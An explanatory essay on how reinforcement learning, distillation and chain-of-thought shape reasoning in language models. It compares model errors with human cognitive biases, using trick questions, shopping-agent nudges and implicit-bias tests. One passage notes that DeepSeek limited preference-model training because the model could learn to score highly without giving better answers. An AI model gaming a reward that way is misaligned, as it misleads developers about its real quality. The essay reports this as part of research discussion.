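1. The model received a question in mathematics, coding or logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning and then the answer.
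2. It wrote 16 separate responses. These differed because the software chooses each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
3. A program scored each response. It compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases, and it also gave credit for following the requested format.
4. An algorithm adjusted the weights to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable.

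The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto choice for this kind of training. It gives each response an "advantage", which measures how much better the response did than the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

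Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem four times and gets it right once. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean reward is μ = 1/4 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 5 cents | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 10 cents | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 10 cents | 0 | −0.58 |

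The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in response 2, including all its intermediate steps, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. If three of the four had been right, each correct response would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so a correct response has more influence when correct responses are rare. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

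The rewards don't depend on the quality of the reasoning. A response that reaches "5 cents" through a bad argument gets the same credit as one that does the algebra properly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training should favour good reasoning anyway. Let *p* be the share of chains of thought that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. In a large group, the average advantages are:

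- for sound chains, (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ
- for unsound chains, −*p*(α − β) / σ

With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these are about +0.97 and −0.24. Sound reasoning gains on average whenever α is greater than β, but an unsound chain that happens to end in the right answer also gains. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right half the time, the difference between α and β can be small.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which the model wrote more than five million responses. Its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens as it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this behaviour after the initial training on text, and did not reward it for length. Longer responses presumably became more common because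 they led to the right answer more often.

The chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also trained the model on general tasks that have no single correct answer, using other networks to predict which responses people would prefer. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 steps, because the model could learn to get high scores without giving better answers if it trained on them for longer.

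### Does the training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the kind of reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that it could already produce.

To test this, they gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance per attempt will usually fail a single-attempt test, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. So if training creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when both have hundreds of attempts.

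In these tests it did not. On mathematics, coding and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a training run that Yue and colleagues followed, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The model seems to have concentrated on approaches that usually worked and lost some rarer ones that occasionally solved other problems.

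Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the solutions it tended to write itself. They checked only two problems, though, so this adds little to the main result.

Wen and colleagues replied that pass@*k* counts lucky answers as successes, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was right and another language model judged its chain of thought correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

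Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the chains of thought for problems the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them it had written at least one sound chain. The base models also caught up on coding problems, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard. On the much harder AIME, the researchers could check only a handful of problems, so guessing may matter more there.

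Another possibility is that the answer depends on what the model already knows. Nobody can say exactly what was in most models' training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning then made the models more reliable on problems of that length, but did not increase the number they could solve within 128 attempts. It did increase that number on longer problems, provided that the practice problems were slightly too hard for the models. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already solve occasionally, also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the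 conflicting studies, because Yue and colleagues used ordinary mathematics and coding problems, which pre-training already covers well.

Learning to solve longer problems is different from discovering a new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model arithmetic with scrambled symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The first type is easiest to solve by working forwards, and the second by working backwards, undoing each operation in turn.

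One version of the model was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward solutions, and a third on a mixture. All three reached about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, but the mixed version scored at least 95% because it had learned which method to use for which problem. Neither single-method version invented the other method. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reported that reinforcement learning strengthened separate mathematical skills, but that the models usually failed to combine them and almost never solved problems that needed a new strategy.

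The advantage formula helps explain this. If a model never finds a solution, all its advantages are zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then tried three rounds of training, each starting with a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. The method is useful, but the result is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher.

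The most recent result is harder to reconcile with their view. *AuXSpec* (2026), published in November, trained a model with 27 billion weights to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the version before reinforcement learning. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed only one that the earlier version solved. The gap was shrinking as the number of attempts grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve, so the earlier version might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

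No test of this kind can prove that a solution was absent from the starting model, because a language model gives every possible token some probability. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It will find the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance of each correct choice to 90%, the model will find it 12% of the time. So training can produce what is in practice a new ability just by making existing steps more likely. On familiar mathematics, where a base model often succeeds within a few hundred attempts, training mainly makes the model more reliable. On longer or less familiar problems, the same process can let the model find solutions it would almost never have found before, as long as it already has the methods it needs.

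### What the longer chains contain

Reasoning models often write "wait" or try out several possibilities, which can make their answers look more careful. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues studied whether such behaviours correlate with correct answers. They used 15,282 responses from 15 fairly small models, comparing reasoning models with ordinary models, mostly from the same families. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each response for nine behaviours.

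They measured the "lift" of each behaviour, the accuracy of responses that contain it minus the accuracy of responses that don't. They also compared different responses by one reasoning model to the same question, because a model may correct itself more often simply because a question is hard. The table gives both differences in percentage points. The lift figures are for text-only models.

| Behaviour | How often in reasoning models | How often in ordinary models | Lift | Difference on the same question |
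|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |
| Matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning | 66% on MATH-500 | 68% on MATH-500 | +80 | +31 |

Reasoning models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express doubt much more often than ordinary models, but these behaviours have low or negative lift. Well-matched confidence has a very high lift but is no more common in reasoning models. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that developers should not reward longer chains of reasoning or expressions of doubt for their own sake.

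That seems right, but the contrast is probably smaller than the lift figures suggest. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the responses, so it may have labelled confidence as justified more often when the answer was right. Among responses to the same question, self-correction was associated with correct answers almost as strongly as well-matched confidence was. Self-correction matters most after a mistake. Among responses with at least one detected failure, those that contained a self-correction were correct 39 percentage points more often. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 41% of responses with a detected failure, compared with 18% for ordinary models.

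On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models scored higher, 58% to 54%. They took more shortcuts, and on these questions the shortcuts often gave the right answer.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason for the extra self-correction. In one pair of models trained only to imitate example responses, the one trained on reasoning examples already corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1% for the other. A behaviour can also become more common because it suits the practice problems. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues set up their practice problems so that 90% favoured working forwards, the share of forward solutions rose to match.

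### How search trains fast judgement in games

Game-playing programs were turning slow search into fast judgement before reasoning models existed. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, a method explicitly based on dual-process theory. In the board game Hex, a neural network proposes a move in one pass, and a slower tree search works through possible moves and replies before choosing one.

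The search acts as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The network learns to imitate the moves the search chose, then guides the next search towards promising ones. With better guidance, the search can examine good lines more deeply in the same time, so it finds better moves for the network to imitate. The paper compares this to human study: "Repeated deep study gradually improves intuitions."

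*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same cycle to reach superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi. Suppose its network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. The search looks further ahead, finds that A loses a piece, and spends most of its time on B. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards B. In a similar position later, the network may favour B in a single pass, without examining the line that loses the piece. The network also learns to predict who will win, so the search can judge a position without playing the game to the end.

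*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, compares learned networks to System 1 and planning to System 2. In AlphaZero, the network learns to make its fast predictions largely from the results of earlier searches.

Like AlphaZero, a reasoning model is trained by trying many solutions and learning from the better ones. But it learns to reproduce the whole chain of thought, so it remains slow, while AlphaZero's network learns only the result of the search.

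### Distilling the written steps away

Researchers tried the equivalent with a language model in 2024. They had Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, answer questions using various slow methods that write intermediate text. For questions with short answers, they ran the slow method several times and kept the most common answer. Then they trained the same model to give that answer directly, without the intermediate text. The process didn't require anyone to supply the correct answers. It is a form of distillation, although the same model was both teacher and student.

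On two simple tasks it worked well. The slow method here first rephrased the question in more detail and then answered it.

| Task | Direct answer before distillation | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of given words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin shows heads after a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

On the letter task, the student far outperformed its teacher, partly because the most common of eight answers is more reliable than a single answer. Without filtering for the most common answer, accuracy after distillation was 87.5%. Training the model on its own filtered direct answers raised its score to 69.5%, so practice on the task probably helped too.

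Distillation also worked for some tasks that call for judgement. In one, the model compared two chatbot responses. The slow method listed criteria, judged the responses on each and combined the results, which used five to six times as much computation as a direct verdict. After distillation, the model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did. In another task, the model learned to answer questions without being swayed by an opinion in the prompt. Before distillation, it had to rewrite the prompt to do this.

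On GSM8K, the researchers trained the model to give directly the answers it had reached through a chain of thought, but its direct answers remained poor. Errors in the training answers, only 57% of which were correct, probably contributed. The more basic difficulty is probably that these problems take several steps that depend on one another. Other researchers have removed the written steps gradually during training, which works better than dropping them all at once but still less well than writing them out.

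Later work on reinforcement learning suggests a way to tell such tasks apart. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut chains of thought short at various points and measured how much the model's answer changed. It also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where the chains scored low on both measures, training the model without written reasoning improved its accuracy about as much as training with it. The written steps added little on those tasks, so a direct answer would have worked about as well.

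### Practice and automatic skill in people

People also turn slow thinking into fast thinking, a change psychologists call automaticity. A learner driver has to think about when to brake, but an experienced driver does it without deliberating. *A Two-Systems Perspective for Computational Thinking* (2020) gives braking as an example of a trained skill that System 1 carries out.

Practice has limits in people, as distillation does in models. Someone who multiplies often learns many products by heart but still needs working memory to multiply two unfamiliar four-digit numbers. The learning process differs, however. A driver who brakes too late finds out immediately, but the Llama model got no such feedback, because the researchers kept the answers on which its attempts agreed, whether or not those answers were right.

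The speed of an answer doesn't show how much reasoning went into it. If a language model immediately answers "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, it may have remembered the answer from a web page, worked it out in a single pass, or learned it from earlier slow solutions to similar problems. A person can't tell which from the answer alone, but the three differ in how well they carry over to a new problem.

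Evans and Stanovich argued that how far to trust a human intuition depends on the practice behind it. The reliability of a distilled model's fast answers likewise depends on whether the slow method was accurate on the training questions and whether the new question resembles them. If the slow method had usually given the wrong answer, "10 cents", a majority vote would have kept it, and distillation would have taught the model to give it faster.

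## Trick questions and human biases as tests of models

A researcher learns little from a wrong answer to an ordinary arithmetic problem, because the person could have slipped at any step. Trick questions are more informative because their designers know beforehand which wrong answer will tempt people, such as "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem. Giving that answer suggests that the person accepted the first thing that came to mind. A correct answer suggests that the person rejected it, and any other wrong answer suggests a misunderstanding or a miscalculation.

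Even a person's answer to a trick question can be a misleading sign of how they reasoned. Someone who already knows the puzzle can answer correctly without rejecting the intuitive answer, and someone who reasons carefully but badly can arrive at the intuitive error. With language models, prior knowledge is the bigger worry, because their training text probably contains many published puzzles and their solutions.

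### An error that appeared and then vanished

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They used new questions, since the models had probably met the published ones in training. There were 150 reflection problems, 50 of each of these types:

- Price problems have the same form as the bat-and-ball problem.
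- Machine problems give a series of matching numbers. If two machines make two widgets in two minutes, how long do five machines take to make five? "Five minutes" is tempting, but the answer is two.
- Doubling problems describe exponential growth. If a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when was the cave half full? People are inclined to halve 60, but the answer is day 59.

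Another 50 questions were semantic illusions, which contain a false assumption, like the question about Moses and the Ark. One gave the wrong location for the Sagrada Família, and its tempting answer was the church's architect, Antoni Gaudí. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers asked it separately where the church is. They counted the first answer as an intuitive error only if the model then gave the correct location.

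They also gave the questions to 500 people online and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. The table compares the remaining 455 people with three of the models on the reflection problems.

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

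The smallest and oldest models rarely made the intuitive error, mostly because they failed to understand the problems. GPT-1, for example, answered one with "a lot". The error became common only once models could follow the questions, then almost disappeared with the ChatGPT models. The semantic illusions showed the same pattern. GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, people missed it 64% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly.

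The ChatGPT models may have done better than the older models because they usually wrote out steps without being asked, and the older models didn't. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra. Its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, while other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%.

They then asked the ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer, without any explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4's score fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%.

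The 88% figure is hard to reconcile with the view that a direct answer is System 1 and a chain of thought is System 2. When answering directly, GPT-3-davinci-003 nearly always got the problems wrong, while ChatGPT-4 nearly always got them right. Direct answering therefore doesn't produce the intuitive error by itself. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model first came up with the tempting answer and then rejected it.

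Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-4 had something like a well-developed intuition, which people also acquire through practice. To show how little practice a model may need, they put solved examples in GPT-3-davinci-003's prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on machine problems from 2% to 92%, seven raised it on doubling problems from 12% to 92%, and 30 raised it on price problems from 0% to 78%. Each type can be solved with a simple rule. The answer is the time given in the question for machine problems, one day less than the total for doubling problems, and (total price − known price) / 2 for price problems.

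ChatGPT-4 may have learned these rules from similar problems in its training data, which OpenAI has not published. It may also have worked out the answers in a single pass. Memorised rules are a less convincing explanation for its answers to the semantic illusions, which differ much more from one another.

### Mistakes that people rarely make

GPT-3-davinci-003's errors look very human, but results differ for other models and tasks. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models from four companies 12 tasks psychologists had used to study human bias, including Wason's four-card puzzle. They ran each task ten times per model and noted whether each answer was correct and whether it was one people typically give.

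Most of the models' wrong answers differed from the typical human error. GPT-4 made the human error in 4% of its answers and some other error in 15%. For the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the figures were 3% and 70%. Claude 2 had the highest share of mistakes that matched the known human bias, but that share was only about 37%.

Some other errors were odd by human standards. On one version of the card puzzle, Google's Bard correctly worked out which two items to turn over, but named only one in its answer. Bard also reached the right answer through faulty reasoning in 23% of its responses. The same model could answer a question correctly in one run and illogically in the next.

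These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The reflection problems take one short calculation, so there are few ways to get them wrong other than the intended mistake. Tasks about probability and logic leave more room for other mistakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also used published tasks, so familiarity may have affected the scores. GPT-4 solved the original card puzzle nine times out of ten, but only six times out of ten when psychologists had reworded it to make it easier for people. Ten runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the gap, but it might well arise if a model had seen the original many times.

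### Newer models and misleading hints

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* that models available in 2026 no longer make the classic errors on the classic tests. They therefore assembled 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers, rewording the well-known ones to make them harder to recognise. They tested models from eight companies on these problems and on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook, running each model with reasoning switched on and off. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. Reasoning helped nearly every model on the counterintuitive problems, and the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on them.

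One of their problems reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep and offers a switch. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it wins two times out of three. In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth a fortune. The host can't tell the two sheep apart, opens a door with a sheep at random, and reveals the ordinary one. There are three cases, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

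- If the contestant picked the valuable sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. This case keeps its full probability of 1/3.
- If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host would have revealed the valuable one, so this case is ruled out.
- If the contestant picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The chance that the first door hides the valuable sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models wrongly answered "switch", which is a different mistake from the one people usually make. It is the correct answer to the famous version of the problem, and the models presumably learned it from the many texts that explain that version.

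Avena and colleagues also added misleading hints to the counterintuitive problems, presented as the user's suggestions. When the hint was only a wrong answer of the kind human biases produce, accuracy fell by an average of 11% relative to each model's earlier score. It fell by 7% when the researchers added a fallacious argument they had written based on similar biases, and by 34% when they used a wrong solution from another model. Every model did worse, and reasoning did not clearly protect against the hints.

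Arguments modelled on human fallacies thus misled the models far less than arguments written by other models. The researchers suggest that models may be susceptible to one another's style. However, the researchers took each wrong solution from the best-scoring model that had failed the problem, so these arguments may have been harder to refute. Either way, a test that used only human fallacies would have underestimated how easily the models were misled.

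### Asking models to write the trick questions

Rejecting a tempting answer requires noticing that something is wrong with it. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) examined this ability by having eight models write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing test item. In half of the 64 sessions, the models had to invent four items. In the other half, they had to find trick questions that were not already part of such tests. Three language models judged the items. If an item failed, the model that submitted it had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again.

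With a second attempt, the share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. Reasoning models gained no more from the second attempt than other models did. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day and wrote that it was not part of the test, although it is one of Frederick's three original items. On its second attempt, it submitted the same puzzle with the same claim.

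The 85% of failed attempts that repeated the earlier type of failure should be compared with the 75% the researchers would have expected by chance, since a few types, especially copying, were so common. Stronger evidence against real self-correction is that asking for a replacement worked about as well as prepending the keywords or instructions the model had written for itself. The models seem to have benefited mostly from another attempt. However, Weatherhead and colleagues didn't give people the same task, and people also find it hard to invent good trick questions. Newer models have also replaced all eight that were tested.

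### Shopping agents and nudges

Trick questions are rare outside the laboratory, but many websites contain nudges, small design choices that steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. An online shop might select a product in advance. Language models now act as agents that operate websites for users, so researchers have begun to test whether nudges steer the models too.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) adapted a shopping experiment originally run on people. They built an online grocery shop with two products in each of six categories and told agents to pick the one they preferred from each pair. In some shops, one product in each pair was already selected. In others, one product carried a label saying it had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they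 nudged, so an agent unaffected by the nudge would choose the nudged product half the time. The 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made 21,600 choices. Half the agents had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high.

Dual-process theorists classify a preselected option as an automatic nudge, because it works best on people who don't think about it. They classify information about other customers as a reflective nudge, because people have to take it in and weigh it. Halimeh and colleagues predicted that reasoning would weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of information about other customers, and on average it did both.

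Two months later, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, repeated the experiment with three decision models, running each one 600 times. These models, which developers market as "System One models", generate no text and only assign a probability to each available option. The table shows how often each kind of agent chose the nudged product.

| Agent | No nudge | Preselected product | Customer satisfaction label |
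|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language model, high reasoning effort | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

Kaltenpoth and colleagues see a System 1 pattern in the last row because all three decision models responded more strongly to preselection than to the label. They contrast this with the language models at high reasoning effort. But the language models with reasoning switched off also followed the label more often than the preselection, so a lack of reasoning can't fully explain the pattern. The two studies also used slightly different instructions and software, so comparing them directly is risky.

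The averages hide large differences between models. High reasoning effort cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%, leaving the nudge with no visible effect. High effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's compliance with the label from 91% to 99%, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase.

A choice between two brands of pasta has no correct answer, unlike a reflection problem. An agent that knows little about its user's tastes might reasonably prefer the product that satisfied the most customers, so following the label isn't clearly a bias. Accepting a preselected product is harder to defend, because the user had asked the agent to choose. The experiments show that whoever designs a shop can largely determine what these agents buy, and that more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this.

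### Stereotypes and the length of reasoning

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not endorse. Participants use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. In one round, for example, men's names share a key with words about careers, and women's names share one with words about family. The next round reverses the pairing. If people are slower in the reversed round, psychologists infer that they associate careers more readily with men than with women.

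Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test by counting the tokens in a model's chain of thought instead of measuring reaction times. They told a model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, and then gave it one name to sort. In their illustration, the model used 64 tokens to sort "Steve" when the rule fitted the stereotype and 192 when it didn't.

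They ran ten such tests on five reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote an average of 53% more tokens when the pairing went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models also wrote more on most of the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on three, including one about flowers and insects, but on the tests about race and gender it wrote more when the pairing fitted the stereotype. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) sums up the finding by saying that models take longer over information that defies stereotypes, "just like humans", which is a fair description of four of the five models.

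The length of a model's reasoning is less like a human reaction time than it seems. The human test relies on people having to answer before they can deliberate, whereas the models could write at any length. A model may also write more just because an unusual instruction takes more working out. That would reflect an association in its training data, but not necessarily an automatic reaction. Lee and Lai found nothing in the chains of thought available to them that readily explained the difference in length. Claude's reasoning named the Implicit Association Test about 16% of the time, so in many runs it had identified the experiment.

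If deliberation helps people control their associations, reasoning might do the same for models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A model received a list of words and had to attach one of two names to each, such as "Ben" or "Julia". They scored the result as

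score = (share of career words given "Ben") + (share of family words given "Julia") − 1

A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a complete reversal scores −1. The table gives the averages over all 15 stereotypes.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

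Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in two model families and made no significant difference in the others. The Claude result compares the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. The GPT result is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning because it compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways.

Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral, but writers tend to use "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good ones. The models had learned these associations too, and reasoning did not weaken them in any model family. The likely explanation is that developers had trained the models to avoid social stereotypes, and that reasoning gave some of them a better chance to apply that training. If reasoning worked as a general check on automatic associations, it should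 have reduced both kinds.

Even the effect on stereotypes may not be widespread. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found implicit bias in all ten models they tested, and a chain of thought did not significantly reduce it. Stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical decisions, so scores on these tests can matter in practice.

### From the same errors to the same process

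People give certain wrong answers because of a fast, automatic process. A language model that gives the same wrong answers does not necessarily have a similar process.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have produced the answer. But people wrote most of a language model's training text, and it contains their mistakes. A model could give the human error because it learned to imitate people who make it, whatever causes the error in people. GPT-3-davinci-003 could not have copied its answers to new, unpublished test problems, so it must have learned something more general, such as halving the time in a doubling problem. Even so, it may not use that shortcut for the same reasons people do.

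Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people, which is why Evans and Stanovich relied on experiments that strain working memory. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to prevent it from writing out its reasoning. Doing this to ChatGPT-4 brought back only a few intuitive errors, whereas they should have returned reliably if the parallel with people held.

Another approach is to look inside the network. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguish prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it. It found them for four families of bias in a Llama model and a Qwen model, and reduced biased answers by 26 to 32% by adjusting the activity along these patterns. The average cosine similarity between the two models' patterns was only 0.01, where 1 means identical. However, separately trained networks arrange their internal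 numbers differently, so the similarity would probably be near zero even if both models produced the biases in the same way. The adjustments tended to work on the same biases in both models, which points towards some shared organisation, although these results don't show whether people share it too.

The closest parallel with human thinking is the conflict between a model's first guess and its later reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) made reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, to estimate their initial guess, and then let them reason normally. The models wrote 21 to 43% more on questions where the guesses were further from the final answer. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because the models took about as long to reach their first full solution in both cases. They wrote the extra text afterwards, while going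 back over that solution.

To test whether the guess was the cause, the researchers trained one of the models to make different guesses. Its reasoning was longer after wrong guesses and shorter after accurate ones. The researchers also deleted the question from that model's input as soon as it reached an answer. This cut the text that followed by 31 to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

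This is much better evidence of a shared pattern than a matching wrong answer, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. People also often seem to sense a conflict between an intuition and what they know, as Beucler and De Neys found with the Moses question. But in the model, the conflict depends partly on being able to reread the question. Dang and colleagues found that the model attended unusually strongly to the question after finishing a solution, which seems to let the original guess influence the model again.

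## Pattern matching or reasoning: evidence from altered and harder problems

A trick question tests for one particular mistake. Researchers can also take a problem that a language model already solves, change details that don't affect its logic, and see whether the model still solves it. Sceptics about machine reasoning rely heavily on such tests. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

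1. Someone who solves a problem by reasoning can also solve other versions of it that have the same logic.
2. Language models often fail on such versions, even when they solve the original.
3. So language models solve the original by matching it to patterns in their training data, and not by reasoning.

The first premise is too strong, because it isn't true of people. People do much better on the banana-and-bagel problem than on the bat-and-ball problem, although the two have the same form. They also accept an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. Nobody concludes that people never reason. A weaker, more plausible premise is that the less someone's success depends on irrelevant details, the better the evidence that they are following the logic. The case against models then depends on how much their success varies and what causes the variation.

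### Changed numbers

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 new questions. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant detail. They tested 25 models, all of which wrote a chain of thought. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in per cent.

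| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions that matter | One irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Adding relevant conditions changes a problem's logic and makes it harder for anyone, so those scores are weak evidence for or against the sceptical argument. The scores on questions with new names and numbers are more relevant. Most models did worse on these than on the originals, and changing the numbers affected them more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect so much variation from a school student who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any students.

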